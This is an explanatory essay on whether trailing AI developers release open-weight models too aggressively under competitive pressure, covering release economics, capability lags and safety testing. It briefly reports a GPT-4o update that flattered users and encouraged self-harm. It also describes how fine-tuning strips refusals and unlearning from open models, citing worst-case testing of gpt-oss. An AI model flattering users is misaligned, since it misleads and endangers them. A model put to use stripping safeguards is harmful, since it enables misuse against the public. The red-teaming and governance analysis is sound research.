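# Competitive pressure and the open release of AI models

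## Open release and the argument about competitive pressure

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model can be used only through a service run by its developer or a partner. A company's choice between the two affects its own business and people who never deal with it. One worry in AI governance is that competition distorts this choice. A company behind the leaders may gain attention, users and sales of its other products by publishing a capable model, and may lose little revenue by doing so. It may therefore publish models that it would have held back, or tested for longer, had it weighed the effects on everyone else. Its rivals may then relax their own rules to keep up.

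### Weights and degrees of access

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a UK-led review of the evidence on advanced AI, while copying the finished file of weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's involvement.

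The same review describes a range of arrangements, from closed to open. The most closed models can't be used by anyone outside the company. Others are available through an app, like the image generator Midjourney, or through an application programming interface (API) that other companies' software can call, like Anthropic's Claude. Some developers, including OpenAI, also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further for their own purposes, while the developer keeps the weights. More open models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have public weights that people can download, but their training data is private. A few projects also publish the data and training code, with or without restrictions on use.

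Many people call any downloadable model "open source", but specialists mostly require more. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, asks for training data and code as well as weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source software, set a weaker requirement in its first definition for AI, which accepts detailed information about the training data in place of the data itself. That compromise remains contested, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none met even this requirement.

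DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people modify and sell the model freely. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 once they pass $20 million, so a developer can publish its weights and still claim some of the revenue. Lambert adds that courts have not tested much of this. Licences also do little to stop somebody who intends harm, and the move from API access to downloadable weights matters most for safety.

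### What a developer gives up

A developer cannot take a model back after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its main chat models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way. Hugging Face and other hosting sites can delete a file, which deters many casual users, but copies remain on other people's machines. The developer also cannot force a correction on anyone who has already built on a faulty version.

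Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, jointly produced the framework, so companies selling closed products are not the only ones making this point.

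The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that runs an API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and cut off accounts, but a downloaded model runs on hardware the developer cannot see. Tse and colleagues note that this makes it hard to trace a given misuse to its source or to follow a model's spread. Evidence about harm from open models will therefore tend to be limited, whether the harm is common or rare.

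Users of a downloaded model can also remove its safeguards by switching off its filters and training it to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training undoes the safeguards of any model, so developers can at most make removing them laborious. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already circulate, and ordinary customisation can weaken safeguards unintentionally. The problem is milder for closed models because, although attackers still often get past their protections, the developer can notice and respond.

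People who can download an open model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. That limit weakens with time. An August 2025 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a running collection from the AI research group Epoch AI, is that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

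The same loss of control is much of what users value in open models. Researchers can examine a model's internals, hospitals and firms can keep confidential data on site, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model that its developer had no commercial reason to adapt for them. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* recounts that when Hugging Face came under cyberattack, closed models refused to help with its defence, so it used GLM instead. Open release therefore has external benefits, which go to people other than the developer, to weigh against its external harms.

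### The frontier in December 2026

The frontier is the set of the most capable models publicly available at a given date, whether open or closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, had 323. Anthropic's lead over other closed developers is less secure. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that on another Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum effort setting and tied with its closest rivals at a lower one.

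Raschka converted the gap in points into a capability lag, the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's 177 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The measure excludes anything companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best private models may well be longer.

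Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own computer-security tests on GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model in that field. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index and has a separate version for security skills. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

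| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | mid-2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
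| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | about 3 months |

Estimates put open models about three or four months behind closed ones on general ability, and further behind on security. The trend is less clear. AISI found that the security lag had narrowed from the six to ten months measured in its earlier tests, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag had widened slightly between October 2025 and the following spring. Mozilla's estimate warrants some caution because Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it is consistent with Epoch's.

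A trailing developer is one whose best model is behind the frontier or widely seen as behind it, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Amazon. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's reading of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the four highest-ranked models were closed and the next four were open. The ranking alone cannot show whether being behind leads companies to release open models, because most of the strong open models are also Chinese, and RedMonk points out that the Chinese government has funded open weights as a route to AI leadership.

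### The argument in five premises

Written out as an argument, the worry about competition runs as follows.

1. A trailing developer gains more from opening a model than a leading developer does.
2. Part of the harm from an open release falls on people other than the developer.
3. The trailing developer therefore releases more aggressively than a safety-minded developer would.
4. Its releases lead rivals to loosen their own release policies.
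5. The result is worse for the public than coordinated caution would be.

The safety-minded developer in premise 3 is a standard of comparison and need not exist. It gives as much weight to harms and benefits to outsiders as to its own gains. A developer releases aggressively if it releases a more capable model than the safety-minded developer would, releases it sooner, or releases it with less testing and protection.

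Premise 1 is economic. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk explains such releases by calling open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Nvidia wants to sell chips and Alibaba wants to sell cloud services. Both products are complements of AI models, which means they sell better when models are cheap. A leader that makes its money by selling access to its model would be giving away its product. A year after Garman's remark, Amazon published Ergo's weights, which at least shows that a company can change its view of the economics.

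Premise 2 is empirical. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but its size is uncertain. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, whose victims have no dealings with the developers. For language models, the evidence is more often about what a model could do than about harm it has done. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. They did not measure how often criminals have done the same.

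Premise 3 mixes economic reasoning with a factual claim about conduct, and premises 1 and 2 are not enough to justify its "therefore". Outsiders share in the benefits of a release as well as the harms. If the external benefits are larger, a company that considers only its own interest will publish too little. The inference holds only where the external harms outweigh the external benefits for the particular model, date and amount of testing. Premise 1 also supports the inference less than it first appears to, because any developer that ignores harm to others may release too much if release pays, and premise 1 only identifies the developers for whom it pays most.

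*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives an example of how developers have behaved. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing and trained versions of it to behave maliciously, to see how dangerous they could become. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. This fits the premise, but it is only one episode, and the two companies may have run tests they did not publish.

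Premise 4 is also empirical, and without it the argument is a complaint about individual companies rather than a race between them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that open and closed ecosystems influence each other, which is too general to establish that release policies move in the direction the premise requires. The gpt-oss case suggests a possible mechanism. OpenAI released the model partly because it judged it not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target. If companies judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, each rival's release can make the next one easier to justify. Better evidence would be a company that relaxed its safety framework (its published rules on testing and protection before release) and cited a competitor's release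 as the reason.

Premise 5 is a value judgment that also rests on facts. *Coordinated caution* means developers follow a shared standard and delay releases that fail it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contains a strong version of the case for such a standard, with tiers of access and a rule that a model which "cannot be released safely" should stay unreleased. On the other side, Lambert lists supporters of open models who ask how anyone could trust a single group to govern such a powerful technology. More evidence about misuse would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because the two sides also differ over how much risk to accept to keep power dispersed. A shared standard might protect the leading developers' revenue as well as the public, and it might fail as soon as one developer outside it had a capable model to publish. Someone could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth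 on any of these grounds.

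## What a safety-minded developer would do

Premise 3 compares trailing developers with a safety-minded one, so it needs a definition of "safety-minded" that readers can apply to a particular release. A safety-minded developer considers all its options for a model: publish the weights now, publish them later, publish a weaker version, sell access only, or shelve it. It estimates how each option would affect itself and everyone else, then chooses the one with the highest expected net benefit, counting others' gains and losses the same as its own. "Everyone else" includes people who never use the model. It also includes rival companies, since attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

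A safety-minded developer accepts some risk when the expected benefit is larger. It can only act on what it could know at the time, so whether a release was aggressive depends on what the developer could have known then, not on whether the release caused damage. This includes what it could have learned from affordable tests, because otherwise a developer could excuse any release by not testing.

### Four ways to release aggressively

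A developer can depart from this standard in how capable a model it publishes, when it releases the model, how thoroughly it tests it, or what safeguards it builds in. It may be cautious in some of these respects and not in others. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was cautious, but training the model to find security flaws was much less so. How to judge the release as a whole depends on how much weight each decision deserves.

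Openness is not on the list because a weak open model that its developer has tested well is a more cautious release than a closed model rushed onto the market. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was closed, but it still reached the public with a serious fault.

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can judge it as it will run, with its filters and account checks in place, while the developer of an open model has to judge the most that a well-equipped attacker could get out of the weights. Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on how well society could absorb the harm, so the same weights could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once defenders have caught up.

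### A worked example

The figures below are in arbitrary units and measure the change relative to keeping the model closed. Expected harm is the harm to outsiders weighted by its probability. The total is the developer's gain plus the outsiders' benefit minus the expected harm.

| Case | Developer's gain | Outsiders' benefit | Expected harm | Total | Self-interested choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
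| Trailing developer, lower harm | +30 | 40 | 60 | +10 | Open |
| Trailing developer, higher harm | +30 | 40 | 90 | −20 | Open |
| Leading developer | −150 | 190 | 30 | +10 | Stay closed |

The trailing developer opens its model in both cases, because it gains 30 either way and the harm falls on other people. Compared with staying closed, opening is better for everyone taken together when the harm is 60, but worse when it is 90. The leader makes the opposite mistake. Opening its model would leave outsiders 160 better off but lose the company 150 in sales, so it withholds a model that a safety-minded developer would publish.

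Private incentives can therefore lead companies to release too much or too little. When a company gains from an open release, the release is a mistake only if its net harm to outsiders exceeds that gain. Being behind makes this mistake possible, since a company that would lose money from an open release has no selfish reason to make one. It doesn't make the mistake certain, so premise 3 needs evidence about real releases.

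Real developers also have more than two options. Suppose the trailing developer facing a harm of 90 could spend two months on testing and safeguards. The delay reduces the benefit to the company and to outsiders by 5 each, and the work cuts expected harm to 55. The total is then 25 + 35 − 55, or +5, which is better than releasing at once (−20) or staying closed (0). The company still prefers to release at once because it gains 30 instead of 25. Its mistake is releasing before doing this work, so a critic who objected to open release itself would have misidentified the problem.

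Nobody can fill in such a table precisely for a real model. Some of the harm may also fall on the developer through lawsuits or lost trust, which would narrow the gap between its interest and the public's. Outsiders can observe which model a company published, when, after which tests and with what protection.

### Testing the worst case

To estimate the harm from an open release, a developer has to know what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Many earlier releases came with figures on how often the model refused harmful requests, but those figures describe the model as released, not the versions attackers would make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends judging the worst case by analysing what an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight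 model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. In July, about a week before the new date, he announced another delay for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo). The model came out on 5 August, roughly three weeks behind the July schedule. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publish it, including a wish to stop being on the "wrong side of history" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

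*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the main safety study, appeared the same day. It considered an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers trained gpt-oss further, as this attacker would, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score.

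In one round of training, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of ability elsewhere. They also tried, through further training, to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For computer security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

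They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its internal threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the rest. It generally beat the other open models, though often only slightly. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models could complete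 an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. They gave malicious training only to their own model, which strengthens that conclusion, because it means they understated what an attacker could get from rival models and, if anything, overstated the gap. But a better-prepared attacker might get further than they did, because they used little training data and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack. A safety-minded developer would want to know how many people would misuse the model and how much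 damage they would do, and capability scores can only narrow down the answers.

Outsiders had some influence on the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company showed a draft to SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve the reviewers marked as most urgent. It declined, for example, an urgent request to use stronger supporting software for the model in every test, saying it expected little gain. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that the model stayed below the threshold. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made this decision without external oversight. The outside review doesn't fully answer that objection, because the reviewers could not stop the release.

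A second American company, Thinking Machines, has since run a similar test on its model Inkling, which it published in July 2026. The company was founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and finding that they offered no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models. Four outside organisations tested the model before release. The company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

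As described, this test was weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines reports removing refusals but does not report also training the model to be good at dangerous tasks, and it gives conclusions without scores. In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

### Safeguards that survive modification

After testing a model for danger, a developer may want to reduce that danger in a way that downloaders can't easily undo. Refusal training doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does most "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. When other researchers attack unlearning methods, the best last for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, though the methods' inventors often report that they withstand further training on thousands of examples.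 Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated training examples were enough to undo the unlearning.

Filtering the training data works better, because a model can't recover knowledge it never learned. Before training, the developer runs a classifier over the text and removes whatever it flags. Casper and colleagues describe a filter for biological threats that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from language models that undoing a filter takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. Developers of biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, which models genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

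Filtering can also remove too little to matter. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had no such cut, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. They note a possible upside, that attackers may gain little by adding the removed text back. The simpler reading is that the remaining half was enough to learn from.

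Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, try to filter more precisely by removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. They concede that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but consider it safer than relying on current post-training safeguards.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of a web text collection. They trained a model on the rest, and after every 50 steps they took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Then they attacked the finished models by training them on medical research papers. They measured how much of this text a model needed before it could predict such papers as well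 as a model trained without the filter.

| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens to undo it, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

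At the larger size, suppression made the attacker use about 20 times as much text as document filtering alone, compared with three times at the smaller size. If that trend continued, big models would be easier to protect than small ones. But the larger model tested is less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and medical knowledge may not behave like the knowledge needed for a weapon. Suppression's advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack when the model was tested on answering medical questions rather than predicting medical text.

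Two million tokens is also worryingly little text, perhaps twenty novels' worth and 0.010% of what the model saw in training. Casper and colleagues similarly note that even if a safeguard withstands thousands of training steps, an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle might be finding suitable dangerous text to train on, but they regard that as an open question.

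An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues report that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. So filtering helps most against people who don't know what to look for. It may help least in computer security, where attacking and defending a system require largely the same knowledge.

### Delay and staged access

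When a developer can't remove a dangerous skill from a model, it can still control who gets the model first. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. A developer may publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even from versions that others have modified to be harmful. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. In the middle zone, a developer could sell a closed model with monitoring and customer checks, but those safeguards stop working once the weights are public. The developer of an open model would therefore limit access to vetted researchers or approved downloaders, or offer an API while it decides whether to publish the weights.

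Thinking Machines proposes a similar sequence. A developer starts with a small group of API users, widens access while watching for misuse, and publishes the weights if the evidence supports it. Before publishing them, the developer can offer a service that lets customers fine-tune the model without downloading it. This gives customers much of the benefit of openness, and the developer can still cut off their access. Thinking Machines sells such a service. Defenders can use the early stages to repair their systems. The company admits that it hasn't settled the hardest question, which is what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Without a rule for when to stop, staged access could become a fixed schedule for release.

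Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and opened the weights after two weeks of evaluation with them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said this was the first time to his knowledge that a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote its framework for open models jointly with Z.ai, so he is not an independent observer, but his claim is easy to check.

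Two weeks is enough for partners to find and report flaws, but many organisations take longer to install the fixes. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment that October showed that the delay had not reduced the model's ability to exploit flaws.

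## Why a trailing developer gains more by opening its model

A company that opens a model loses some sales of access to it but gains something elsewhere. Premise 1 is that a trailing developer does better from this exchange than a leader would. That could be true even if both lost money by opening, and then neither would have a selfish reason to do it. The worry about competition therefore depends on a slightly stronger claim, that the trailing developer gains more than it loses.

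### Forgone revenue

Suppose that opening a model costs its developer 40% of its sales of access, because some customers start running the model themselves and others move to cheaper hosts. Suppose also that opening brings in $0.5 billion elsewhere. A leader that sells $10 billion of access a year loses $4 billion and ends up $3.5 billion worse off. A trailing developer that sells $0.1 billion loses only $0.04 billion and ends up $0.46 billion better off. (For simplicity, this treats sales as pure profit. In practice a company also saves the cost of serving the customers who leave.)

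If R is yearly sales of access, s is the share of those sales lost by opening the model, and B is the gain elsewhere, opening is worth B − sR. This is positive only when R is below B/s, which is $1.25 billion in this example. The table shows variations on the example, in billions of dollars.

| Developer | Access sales | Sales lost (40%) | Gain elsewhere | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
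| Leader with a large related business | 10 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Trailing developer | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | +0.46 |
| Trailing developer with little else to sell | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Trailing developer with many loyal customers | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

A developer's rank alone doesn't determine whether it gains or loses by opening its model. A company with a mediocre model and loyal customers stands to lose access revenue, just as a leader does, and a leader with a large enough related business may profit from opening. Premise 1 applies to companies with little access revenue, and trailing developers are often, but not always, such companies.

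In *The Economics of Technology Sharing*, Lerner and Tirole (2004) give the same condition for software. They write that releasing code makes sense if the extra profit on related products exceeds what the code would have earned as a closed product.

The share lost, s, is less than 100% because customers often want more than the weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists some reasons they stay with an established supplier: bundles with other products, switching costs, the capacity to serve many users, and contracts they trust. Even the leader in the example could open its model if these reasons kept its lost sales to 5% or less and it could hold its price. But once anyone can host a model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of renting the chips, so the developer earns less even from the customers who stay. A licence like Moonshot's,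 which requires large resellers to make a separate agreement, may recover some of that lost income.

Training costs don't appear in the formula because the company has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to publish. Matt Garman's remark that he wouldn't give away something he had spent billions on makes sense if he could have sold it for billions. If nobody would have paid much for the model, the expense is no reason to keep it closed, though it may be a good reason not to train another model.

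A developer that expects to catch up also has to consider future sales, since it can't withdraw weights it has already released. But it can keep its next model closed, and the open model will compete with the new one only until the open model goes out of date.

### Customers and related products

Customers have little reason to choose a closed model that is a little worse than the leader's and similarly priced. Opening the model gives them things the leader doesn't offer. They can modify it and run it on their own machines, and, as Lerner and Tirole noted of software, they know that nobody can take it away. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a July 2026 open letter in which model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations made much the same case to customers worried about depending on one supplier.

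This advantage shrinks when other developers open comparable models. Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open model, and its Chinese rival MiniMax had the only open model that accepted images and video directly. Between 15 and 17 July, Z.ai's shares (listed under its older name, Zhipu AI) fell 35.1% and MiniMax's fell 17.1%, according to Taboga. He doesn't treat these falls as measured effects of the release, because companies were also reporting earnings, investors were revaluing chip makers and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating. Still, both stocks fell much further than those of the chip makers, as expected if investors had valued the two companies for a position that Moonshot was about to share. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that the market shares of open and closed models in one marketplace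 move with their relative price and capability, which suggests that customers there don't stay with a model just because it is open.

Opening a model can also help a developer sell more of a complement, a product used together with the model. Amazon, for example, sells computing time and designs its own AI chips. In a well-known essay, *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky argued that a company wants its product's complements to sell at the commodity price, the low price that results when many sellers offer interchangeable goods, because that raises demand for its own product. Spolsky used this to explain why IBM paid for open-source software while building a consulting business, and why Netscape gave away its browser while selling server software.

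The strategy works only if the developer has a second product that competitors can't easily copy. Spolsky gives the example of Sun Microsystems, a hardware company that promoted free software and created Java, which let programs run on anyone's hardware. If both succeeded, Sun would have nothing left to sell for much more than it cost to make. An AI laboratory whose only other product is hosting its own model faces a similar problem once it publishes the weights, because any cloud company can host them too.

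Even a company with a good second product may gain less than it hoped. Netscape's server business did badly, and the company's new owner dropped it. Customers may also find a free product too much trouble to adopt. Spolsky liked the open-source browser Mozilla but didn't switch, because he was used to a keyboard shortcut it lacked. A free model also increases demand for everybody's chips, including those of companies that paid nothing towards it. Lerner and Tirole expect this free-riding to limit how much companies spend on open projects.

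A company that opens its model can gain through the complements it sells, whether its model is ahead or behind. In *Industry Equilibrium with Open-Source and Proprietary Firms*, Llanes and de Elejalde model an industry in which every firm sells a main product together with a private complement. Firms choose to be open or closed purely for profit, and both kinds can coexist. A company that is behind gives up less revenue by opening its model. The share prices after Kimi K3 also suggest that complements matter. Alibaba lost 0.7%, Tencent lost 1.3% and Xiaomi gained 3.9%, although all three regularly publish strong open models. Taboga points to their other businesses as the likely reason.

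Wide adoption may help a developer sell later products. If programmers build tools around one family of models, the next model in that family is easier for them to use. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. A software company can also release a product hoping that its way of doing things becomes the technical standard.

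The developer profits, though, only if people have a reason to stay with its models. If their tools work equally well with a rival's model, they can leave when a better one appears. Where standards do discourage switching, they may already be keeping people with the leader. Lerner and Tirole observe that strong network effects, where a product is worth more to each user the more users it has, can leave the second-best product with a tiny share of the market. Its developer then gives up little revenue by giving it away, but the same network effects make the leader hard to displace.

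### Help from outsiders

People who download a model may improve it. Early derivatives of Meta's LLaMA models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, surpassed the originals, according to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). But these improvements don't necessarily reach the developer's own model. Maintainers of an open-source program can merge a programmer's correction into the next version, whereas a fine-tuned model is a separate set of weights. The developer can learn from published methods and data, but so can its competitors, and people who adapt a model for private use may publish nothing. The developer also needs its own products in which to use the improvements.

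Publishing good work can help a company recruit. Lerner and Tirole argue that people work harder for their reputation when the relevant audience can see the work and learn about their talent from it. They cite a study of the Apache web server project in which contributors who reached high rank earned 14 to 29% more, whether or not their jobs involved Apache. This suggests that some of the reward goes to individuals rather than the company, which may then have to pay more to keep them.

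A release can also win over customers and the public, although some of that goodwill may be undeserved. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes critics who accuse companies of "open washing", or claiming openness to seem more ethical than they are. If the public accepts such claims too readily, a company can get the credit without publishing its data or doing much testing. A company gains less if the public becomes more sceptical or open releases become routine.

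A developer that doesn't have enough chips to serve a popular model can also publish the weights and let users and cloud companies run it on their own computers. This would suit a company like Moonshot, which had to pause new subscriptions after Kimi K3 came out because it couldn't meet demand. But the developer usually earns nothing when somebody else runs its model, and it doesn't see how people use it. If it has spare chips, or could rent more at a price its customers would cover, it loses by sending those customers elsewhere.

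### Lowering the leader's prices

A free model may force the leader to charge less. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. In one economic model that Lerner and Tirole survey, a commercial firm lowers the price of its operating system in response to competition from a free one.

A trailing developer benefits from lower prices on the leader's models only in some circumstances, such as when it buys a lot of AI itself or hopes to leave the leader with less money for its next model. If it mainly sells access to its own model, it will probably have to cut its prices too. Every other rival of the leader gets the same benefit without giving anything away, so no single company has much reason to open its model just to push the leader's prices down.

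The damage may also fall mainly on companies other than the leaders. In the days when Z.ai's shares fell by more than a third, futures linked to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic fell 1.8%. These futures may trade too thinly to be reliable, but their prices don't suggest that the leaders suffered most. R1 doesn't appear to have done the leaders lasting harm either. Taboga reports that over the following eighteen months, use of closed models kept growing while use of open models rose sharply.

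### Behind, or only thought to be

A trailing developer may have a weaker model, or customers and investors may only think it does. Sales can be low in both cases, so either kind of company may have little to lose by opening its model. An underestimated company has more to gain, because it can prove its ability by letting people examine the model. If the model really is weaker, opening it confirms the critics' view, and the company has to rely on other gains, such as sales of complements.

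DeepSeek fits the first description fairly well. When R1 was released on 20 January 2025, it was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, and Nvidia lost 17.0%. Open weights probably helped outsiders judge the model, but R1 was also unusually cheap, and commentators attributed part of the reaction to DeepSeek's statements about its training costs. A developer can also correct a poor reputation without releasing weights, because outsiders can test a closed model through an API. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot announced it, when the release of its weights was scheduled but had not yet happened.

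Whether a developer is really behind or only underestimated matters for safety. A developer that is behind publishes a model weaker than the best closed ones, so companies and governments may already have had some months to prepare for its abilities. An underestimated developer could have the same commercial reasons to publish a frontier model, but companies and governments would not have had that time to prepare.

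### What the economic work predicts

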